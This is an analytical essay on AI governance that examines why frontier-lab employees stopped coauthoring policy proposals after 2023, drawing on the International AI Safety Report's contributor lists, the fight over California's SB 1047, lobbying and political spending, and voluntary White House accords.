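The mandate for the report came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, counts 28 countries and the European Union as founders, while Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, counts 30 countries plus representatives of the EU and the United Nations. Bengio modeled the report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Britain, which hosted the summit, commissioned Bengio and supplied a secretariat. According to the UK government (2025), it will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for the report.

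The division of labour comes from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures that appeared that February. Together with the account of the review process in the 2026 edition, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. Each participating government nominates one expert to an advisory panel. The panel comments on the scope, but the Chair decides it.
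2. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat, which draws its staff from Britain's AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and from Mila in Montreal, handles recruitment and advises him on whom to choose.
3. The writers summarise existing research, and outside specialists review the early drafts.
4. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft.
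5. The writers revise the text. If the panel cannot agree on a point, the Chair decides it, and members who still object to the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

Bengio has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's authority was most visible in January 2025. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model that far exceeded those of earlier systems. Bengio then added a chair's note to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

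### Counting the contributors

The table counts the people named on the contributor pages of each edition.

| Role | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writers, including lead writers | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Scientific coordinator, scientific lead or advisers to the Chair | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Advisory panel | 32 | 33 | Names not printed |
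| Secretariat, named staff | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| **Frontier-lab staff in any of these roles** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Companies thanked as reviewers | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Frontier labs among those companies | 0 | 2 | 3 |

These figures are based on printed affiliations. The 2026 figures exclude the advisory panel because that edition lists the panel's countries and refers readers to a website for the members' names. The United States, home to most of the frontier labs, nominated a Commerce Department official to both earlier panels but is not on the 2026 list.

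Some panel members worked for companies. Japan's nominee in 2024 and 2025 was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and the Philippines chose Dominic Ligot of CirroLytix, a data firm. Microsoft and Meta had no staff in any role, though Pascale Fung had been a senior adviser before she joined Meta. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists her with a note that she contributed before the move. Paul Christiano's entry has a similar note about his move to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, so the notes were not used only for moves to companies.

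Former lab staff could write for the report. Girish Sastry, who used to do policy research at OpenAI, is listed as independent in the writing group of both full editions.

Two shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* came out between the full editions. The first, published in October 2025, described new capabilities and their risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The second, published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The October update had 18 writers and the November one 13, none from a frontier lab. The acknowledgements in both list a few individuals who gave comments, but no companies.

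### The written rule on interests

The only provision in the 2024 rules that bears on conflicts of interest requires reports to be "transparent about the sources used and the interests of those contributing to outputs". The rules do not bar company employees from writing, and they contain no list of disqualifying interests or procedure for recusing a writer with a conflict. Another principle, that the process should include experts with a breadth of views, could even have been a reason to invite someone from a lab.

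The sections on how to organise the work apply only to the interim and first full editions, and the government promised to review the rules before any further reports. The UK government's web notice introducing the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), was last updated in July 2025, to change only the list of panel members. No separate rule on writers' company ties for the 2026 edition seems to be public.

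The reports also do little to meet the transparency requirement. They give each contributor's name and usually one affiliation, and their contents pages list no section for declarations of interest. The interim edition lists only a Berkeley affiliation for Dawn Song, a senior adviser, although she declared positions at companies in *Science* that same month.

By independence, Bengio mostly means independence from governments. In the forewords to the interim and first full editions, he says it was important to him that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise describe an independent writing team with full discretion over the content. A writer on leave from OpenAI could have met that standard, provided nobody dictated the text.

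Bengio co-chairs the newer United Nations scientific panel on AI. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story published by The Standard in July 2026, described the panel's 40 members as serving "independent of any government, institution or company". This wording explicitly covers companies, but it could mean that company employees are ineligible, or only that members must not take instructions from an employer.

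### Companies as reviewers and as sources

Companies had no visible part in the interim edition, which acknowledges five British organisations, none of them a company. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers in January 2025, along with Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI was not, and it is unclear whether it declined, missed the deadline or was never asked. By 2026, all three frontier labs were reviewers.

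The 2026 edition also thanks several dozen informal reviewers, without listing their affiliations. They include Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, the Google executive James Manyika and four coauthors of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone). Under the 2023 paper's broad rule for authorship, Dafoe might well have been a coauthor of the 2026 report, so some of the apparent fall in lab authorship comes from a stricter definition of authorship.

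The reports do not include reviewers' comments, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies asked for or whether they got it. The 2026 edition dropped several subjects covered in 2025, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" but does not say with whom, and says it also avoids overlap with the UN panel. AI companies would presumably welcome less attention to copyright and energy use, but there is no evidence that any of them requested it.

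The labs have much more influence as sources. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. Of the first 85 references, which mostly support the chapter on capabilities, 21 have one. The rule misses some company research. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback has no asterisk, presumably because it appeared in conference proceedings.

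Some findings rely entirely on the companies' own claims. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. All three references for the new safeguards carry asterisks. An employee of one of these labs on the writing team would have been assessing their own employer's claims, which is a stronger reason to keep lab staff off an evidence review than concern about lobbying.

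### Reports that recommend and reports that don't

The 2024 rules forbid policy recommendations, so the report isn't a governance proposal under the strict definition. Even the advisory panel, whose members governments chose, gave only technical feedback and endorsed no regulatory approach. The report still influences proposals because it describes the measures governments are considering, such as safety frameworks, testing before release and if-then commitments, and assesses the evidence for them.

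The report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models is a better test case. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it after vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. He chose three people from outside the companies to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), neither supports nor opposes any particular bill, but it favours public disclosure of companies' safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing of models and a system for reporting incidents.

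Its writers came mainly from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, and none listed a frontier-lab affiliation. Li is a partial exception to the report's academic character, since she also runs World Labs, an AI start-up she cofounded. The working group published a draft in March 2025 on which the labs could again comment, and Anthropic responded publicly.

Academics wrote the California report even though it gave advice, so the ban on recommendations probably did not keep lab staff off the international one. Both governments wanted advice about companies they might later regulate, and both put academics in charge. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also wrote for all three editions of the international report, and Deborah Raji worked on the California report and the first two international editions.

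### How far the convenor's choices explain the absence

The written rules explain very little of the labs' absence from the writing team, since Bengio could have appointed an OpenAI researcher without breaking any of them. His discretion over appointments explains much more. *Frontier AI Regulation* drew a quarter of its writers from the frontier labs, and the same share would have meant about seven of the 29 writers in January 2025. Instead, none of the three labs had a writer from the interim edition onwards, though they later took part as reviewers. That fits a convenor who wanted writers without company ties, although Bengio does not state such a policy in any edition.

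Governments chose the advisory panel's members, and most nominated officials or academics. The US and UK governments, which had the most lab staff to choose from, each had one seat and gave it to one of their own officials. The lack of lab staff on the panel is therefore weak evidence about what Bengio wanted, and even weaker evidence about whether the labs were willing to take part.

The labs may also have turned down invitations to write. Drafting a long report is a much bigger commitment than commenting on one, and a company might be reluctant to let an employee spend months on a text over which someone else had final authority. Bengio has not published his invitations. The labs did later send comments, but reviewing takes a company little effort and leaves it with no responsibility for the result.

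The report and the *Science* article are also not fully independent evidence that labs were withdrawing. Bengio and Mindermann had leading roles in both, and Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang coauthored the article and were senior advisers to the January 2025 report. Treating the two as separate signs largely counts the preferences of one group of academics twice.

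## California's SB 1047 and the companies' response

Governor Newsom commissioned the California report after an eight-month fight over SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although several of its requirements resembled ideas that OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff had helped propose in July 2023. This makes the fight the best test of whether opposing a particular bill discouraged coauthorship.

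### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 with the backing of the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April would have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

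In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed making outside audits mandatory under SB 1047 and abolished an exemption for developers who certified, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The committee also limited the shutdown requirement to models the developer controlled, because publishers of open models had feared having to build in a remote off switch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Wiener proposed further amendments in August in response to several parties, including Anthropic. The center's sister organisation sponsored the bill, but Anthropic confirmed in its own letters that legislators adopted many of its suggestions.

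The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom received it on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, while smaller models could be just as dangerous.

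### What the bill required

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed by the California State Legislature, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by giving a covered model expensive further training. The Assembly committee estimated in June that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the duties would have fallen mostly on the next generation of models.

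Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer also had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control.

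The bill would have required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

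The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages or order a company to change its conduct. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, they would consider the quality of its protocol, including how it compared with those of developers of similar models.

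The table compares these provisions with the proposals by Anderljung and colleagues.

| Subject | July 2023 paper | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities, with 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs |
| Safety rules | Developers, experts and consumer representatives write standards, which could become law | Each developer writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care |
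| Testing | During and right after training, then a lighter version about every three months | Before release, with a yearly review of procedures |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts examine the model itself, particularly before release | Yearly audit of the developer's compliance with the law |
| Models that remain dangerous | The developer should not deploy them and should consider deleting them | Ban on release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
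| Shutdown | Ability to withdraw a released model quickly | Ability to stop training and all copies the developer controls |
| Customer checks | For users of models with some severe risks | For customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for people who give regulators safety information | Ban on retaliation, and an anonymous channel inside the company |
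| Enforcement | Options from voluntary certification to fines, exclusion from the market and licences | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with no licence |

SB 1047 was milder than the paper's strictest option, because a developer would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model. Its audits would also have checked whether a company was following the law, whereas Anderljung and colleagues wanted outsiders to test the model. The bill was tougher mainly in that its duties were compulsory and came with penalties. It would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power, which would have affected Google and Microsoft both as cloud providers and as AI developers.

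Opponents of the bill could also cite the paper, in which Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature government action could lock in poor rules and left open which agency should be in charge. OpenAI could therefore oppose SB 1047 without contradicting what its employees had written there.

### The companies' letters

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, saying that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California. He thought states should work on narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

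Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had a point, although Kwon did object to state officials enforcing the safety protocols. Kwon did not say that the required tests were unworkable or the penalties too high, and he supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely. But the three federal bills he endorsed covered support for the US AI Safety Institute, access to research computing and education, and as he described them, none would have required OpenAI to do anything. It is unclear from the letter whether OpenAI would have accepted SB 1047's duties if Congress had imposed them.

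In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It wanted developers to publish safety protocols and be honest about following them, but it didn't want the state to dictate what the protocols contained. Under its proposal, if a catastrophe occurred, courts would consider whether a weak protocol had contributed. Anthropic reasoned that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and that even its own policy had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product.

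As Anthropic had requested, legislators removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, dropped a rule on uniform pricing and made the quality of a protocol relevant to liability. They kept the customer checks for computing providers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought companies like his could manage the compliance burden. He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous. Anthropic stopped short of endorsing the bill, but took the most favourable position of any frontier lab.

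Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta, so one of the two outlets may have mixed up the letters. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter. The Markup lists Microsoft among the opponents but doesn't quote its arguments, so its position is less certain than the others'.

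Meta's main concern was open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a mandate to meet standards that did not exist. In the final text, the shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, but a developer still had to take reasonable care over the risks from copies that other people had modified cheaply. Meta therefore had more at stake than companies that kept their weights private.

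On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability regardless of culpability. Those complaints fit the earlier drafts better than the final bill. Legislators had replaced a requirement that developers provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, which makes liability depend largely on the developer's conduct.

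### Lab employees and academics

On 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI urged him in an open letter to sign it. They said they were writing in their personal capacities and argued that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Some signatories worked for companies that were lobbying for a veto.

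In an earlier letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called on AI companies to protect staff who raise concerns about risk. The letter was not about SB 1047, but the Assembly committee quoted it at the start of its analysis of the bill, and the legislature then strengthened the bill's whistleblower provisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had been a governance researcher at OpenAI until he resigned earlier that year. He told reporters that SB 1047 would have prevented a breach of internal safety rules that he said he had witnessed in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly.

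Academics were divided over the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, listed first and second on the *Science* article, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led Newsom's working group, opposed it. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who cofounded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

The two sides did not divide neatly into universities and companies. Li and Stoica had interests in AI businesses. According to the campaign website *Support for SB 1047*, the AI developer Imbue supported the bill outright and expected that it might train a covered model one day. A paper on the bill by academics alone would therefore not necessarily have favoured regulation more, or had fewer company ties, than one with lab coauthors.

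### Did the fight discourage coauthorship?

SB 1047 came too late to explain the author list of the *Science* article. The companies' letters date from June to August 2024, so their opposition could mainly have affected texts planned or drafted from that summer on.

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had no writers from the labs, but Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic reviewed it. Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, so opposing the bill did not keep a company away from the subject altogether. OpenAI had also opposed the bill and did not review that edition, which is more consistent with the idea that opponents stayed away. One missing reviewer is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI did review the next edition.

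This explanation fits Anthropic least well. Anthropic spent the summer negotiating improvements to the bill and ended up cautiously in favour, so it had less reason than OpenAI or Google to keep its employees from recommending similar rules. Yet it had no writers on the international report either. Its staff had barely featured on the joint papers of 2023, so their absence was also less of a change. Something other than hostility to this bill probably kept Anthropic's name off the best-known texts of 2024 and 2025.

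If OpenAI objected only to state legislation, as Kwon's letter suggested, it had no reason to stop staff from coauthoring a paper that recommended federal rules, which might even have helped its case. If it objected to binding duties in general, a joint paper recommending them would have been awkward whether they were state or federal. The companies may also have been less favourable to regulation in private than in public, as Wei and colleagues found more generally. There seems to be no public account of an employee losing permission to coauthor a proposal because of SB 1047, so this part of the explanation is inferred only from the companies' possible motives.

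Some lab employees publicly contradicted their employers by signing the September letter while the bill was pending. Signing a short statement in a personal capacity is much easier than spending months on a paper that lists the company beside the author's name, so the letter is weak evidence of what publication reviewers would have approved. It does suggest that a shortage of willing staff was not the main obstacle.

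### Support for later laws

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0 by the time the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered it in July. Wiener presented it as a way to write the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law, according to a press release on the California State Senate website. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

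Between 2024 and 2025, California's legislation moved closer to Anthropic's position, so the company could support SB 53 without changing its mind. The law has no shutdown requirement or mandatory audits, and its core is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, when it wanted the state to require developers to publish their protocols and be honest about them. The law leaves out Anthropic's other main idea, that a developer with a poor protocol should share liability for a catastrophe.

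In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies that assess AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. OpenAI's support is the more notable change, since two years earlier it had argued that frontier models should be a federal matter. It suggests that when the company opposed SB 1047, it was not firmly against every state law on AI safety.

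These later positions are consistent with a temporary effect, but the best-known texts show little clear sign of a return to joint proposals. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published more than 16 months after the veto, still had no lab writers. Senior lab staff did contribute to the GovAI paper on automated AI research in September 2026, the month Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. But a paper with that many contributors must have been under way before he signed them, and Anthropic had already backed a state safety law a year earlier.

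## Lobbying and the companies' own policy papers

The letters about SB 1047 were one way for a company to put its views to lawmakers without an employee's name on a joint paper. Since 2023, the frontier labs or their executives have also hired lobbyists, answered government requests for comment, published proposals under their own names, worked through an industry body, funded political committees and made voluntary agreements with governments. If this work replaced joint papers, it should have grown most at the labs whose staff disappeared from the author lists, and at about the time they disappeared.

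### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby Congress or US federal agencies file public quarterly reports listing their total spending, the issues and bills they raised, the bodies they contacted and their lobbyists' names. The reports do not split spending by issue, so readers cannot separate what a company spent on AI from what it spent on, say, online advertising. They also leave out state lobbying, including the companies' work on SB 1047, and responses to an agency's public request for comment.

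The table gives the companies' federal spending in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 (fourth quarter only) | 1.76 | 2.99 | 3.75 (to September) |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | Under 3.53 | 5.64 (to September) |
| Google | About 12 | About 12 | 13.10 | About 6.5 (to June) |
| Microsoft | At least 8 | At least 8 | At least 8 | About 5 (to June) |
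| Meta | About 19 | About 24 | 26.29 | 13.0 (first and third quarters) |

The OpenAI figures up to 2025 are sums of the quarterly filings listed by Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier. They match those in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which is also the source of the 2025 totals for Meta and for Google's parent company, Alphabet. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a higher Financial Times figure of $380,000 for OpenAI in 2023, which may include fees to outside firms.

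Anthropic's first two figures come from PowerMap (2026), an online tracker that is less reliable for the larger firms, since it lists Meta's 2025 total under 2024. Anthropic's 2025 figure is only an upper limit of $3.53 million. That is what the company spent in the first half of 2026 according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that this was more than in all of 2025. The rough figures for Google and Microsoft are based on UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

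OpenAI's lobbying spending roughly doubled from $260,000 in the fourth quarter of 2023 to $510,000 in the fourth quarter of 2024. PowerMap describes a sevenfold rise between the two years, but the 2023 filing covers a single quarter. Anthropic's spending has grown faster, from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 (Washington Examiner, *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*) to $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI spent $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology firm (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

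The larger firms were lobbying on this scale long before 2023. In the third quarter of 2013, Google spent $3.4 million and Microsoft $2.2 million, according to The Verge Today's *Apple and facebook ramp up lobbying efforts but still trail google* (2013). Google had spent $4.2 million in the same quarter of 2012, during a federal antitrust investigation. A decade later, in the quarter when *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, Google spent $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Staff from both companies coauthored the paper. Google DeepMind's employees were coauthoring proposals while their parent company lobbied at its usual level, which has barely changed since.

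The labs also lobby on many subjects that the joint papers never covered. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, children's online safety and a bill to shift the electricity costs of data centres from households to companies. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, but also cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and ways to oversee AI safety, both of which overlap with the 2023 proposals.

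The lobbyists usually did not write the papers either. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists Tony Samp, a former senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich. The bills mentioned in the same filing include one of Heinrich's, on computing resources for researchers. Samp worked for the law firm DLA Piper, which also had other clients. Hiring him would not have stopped an OpenAI researcher from writing a paper.

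### Proposals under the company's name

A company that publishes its own proposal controls the wording and doesn't need academics or competitors to agree to it. In March 2025 OpenAI submitted a proposal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ideas for a national AI plan. Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs team, signed it, and no researcher was listed as an author.

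Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) describes the main offer in OpenAI's submission as protection from the growing number of state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with a federal body. OpenAI also wanted export policy that favoured the spread of American AI, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, more energy and data centres, and wider use of AI in government.

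OpenAI's submission differed greatly from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had argued that voluntary measures would probably be insufficient. But the submission doesn't show that OpenAI's researchers had changed their minds. A lawyer or policy executive answers a government's request on the company's behalf, and by March 2025 the request came from an administration that wanted fewer rules.

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025 without individual authors, proposed binding disclosure duties for the largest developers. It suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each covered company would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a summary of its tests when it released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which would give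 whistleblowers a specific violation to report. As with SB 1047, the company did not want the law to prescribe the tests.

By June 2026 OpenAI had a fuller proposal of its own, a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, identifies its most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition for selling AI to the government. The paper objects that OpenAI presented the requirements as a list of duties, when they are really a sequence in which some steps depend on others that the company left unstated.

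Several of these requirements have counterparts in the 2023 paper, so OpenAI's policy work still included those ideas, even if its employees' names appeared less often on prominent joint texts. An academic coauthor might well have raised the critic's objection before publication.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Axios reported in 2023 that the founders wanted the forum to engage with governments on AI policy but did not plan for it to lobby.

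Much of the Forum's published work explains how companies can carry out safety measures. In 2025 it issued a series of technical reports on testing models for dangerous capabilities, on safeguards against misuse, and on outside assessments. The reports draw on member companies' practices and appear under the Forum's name. They count as governance proposals where they recommend how developers should test or protect a model, though they mostly concern what companies do and rarely what a law should require.

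Staff of competing companies pooled their knowledge to produce these reports, but the reports name no individual authors, so this joint work adds nothing to a count of lab coauthors. The reports also lack the outsiders who made the 2023 papers persuasive. An academic or campaigner who objected to a recommendation could at most comment on a draft, whereas *Frontier AI Regulation* had outside coauthors who could refuse to put their names to it.

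Competitors that coordinate may break antitrust law, which limits how far such work can go. According to UA.News, OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection for sharing information. If Congress granted it, the labs could discuss more with each other privately, so the lobbying might increase cooperation without leading to more papers.

### Political committees

Lobbying reports do not include money for election campaigns. American companies may not give directly to candidates for federal office, but they and their executives may give unlimited sums to super PACs, which are committees that campaign independently.

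Leading the Future, a group of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. It opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws and wants a single national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta has funded its own committees, mainly for state elections.

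Anthropic's single gift was more than three times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, so its lobbying reports leave out most of its political spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's gift is a counterexample, and the same article notes that some companies favour more oversight. But he is right that campaign money gives companies a form of influence that few academic authors have.

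### Agreements with the White House

Companies can also agree on terms directly with a government. On 21 July 2023, 15 days after OpenAI posted *Frontier AI Regulation*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection made voluntary commitments at the White House. The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) reports that they promised to test products for security risks and use watermarks to identify AI-generated material. Experts said at the time that the companies were mostly doing these things already.

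*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting on 4 August 2026 between officials and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, held to end confusion over the regulation of frontier models. The government kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller labs. Outsiders therefore could not read and criticise them the way they could every recommendation in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

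On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

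The text fits on one page. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out four layers of control that each company would adopt:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
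3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later make the steps mandatory. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company could therefore choose its own evaluator, and two companies could pass very different audits.

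Amodei told reporters the one-page accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Like *Frontier AI Regulation*, the accord includes outside assessment, but it has no reports to a regulator and no penalties. It is unclear who drafted it, so the signatures are weak evidence of who supplied the ideas, even though the signatories had more authority than any lab coauthor of 2023.

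### Did lobbying replace joint papers?

OpenAI is the best test of this explanation because its quarterly filings are available from the start and it lost several prominent coauthors. The table shows its lobbying spending alongside the main joint texts.

| Quarter | OpenAI's lobbying | Joint texts published |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | No in-house filing listed | *Frontier AI Regulation*, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind authors |
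| October–December 2023 | $0.26 million | Preprint of the *Science* article, with no company affiliations |
| April–June 2024 | $0.48 million | The *Science* article and the interim International AI Safety Report, with no lab affiliations among authors or writers |
| January–March 2025 | $0.56 million | First full edition of the international report, with no lab writers |
| January–March 2026 | About $1.0 million | Second full edition, with no lab writers but all three labs as reviewers |
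| July–September 2026 | $1.53 million | GovAI's paper on automated AI research, with senior lab staff among its contributors |

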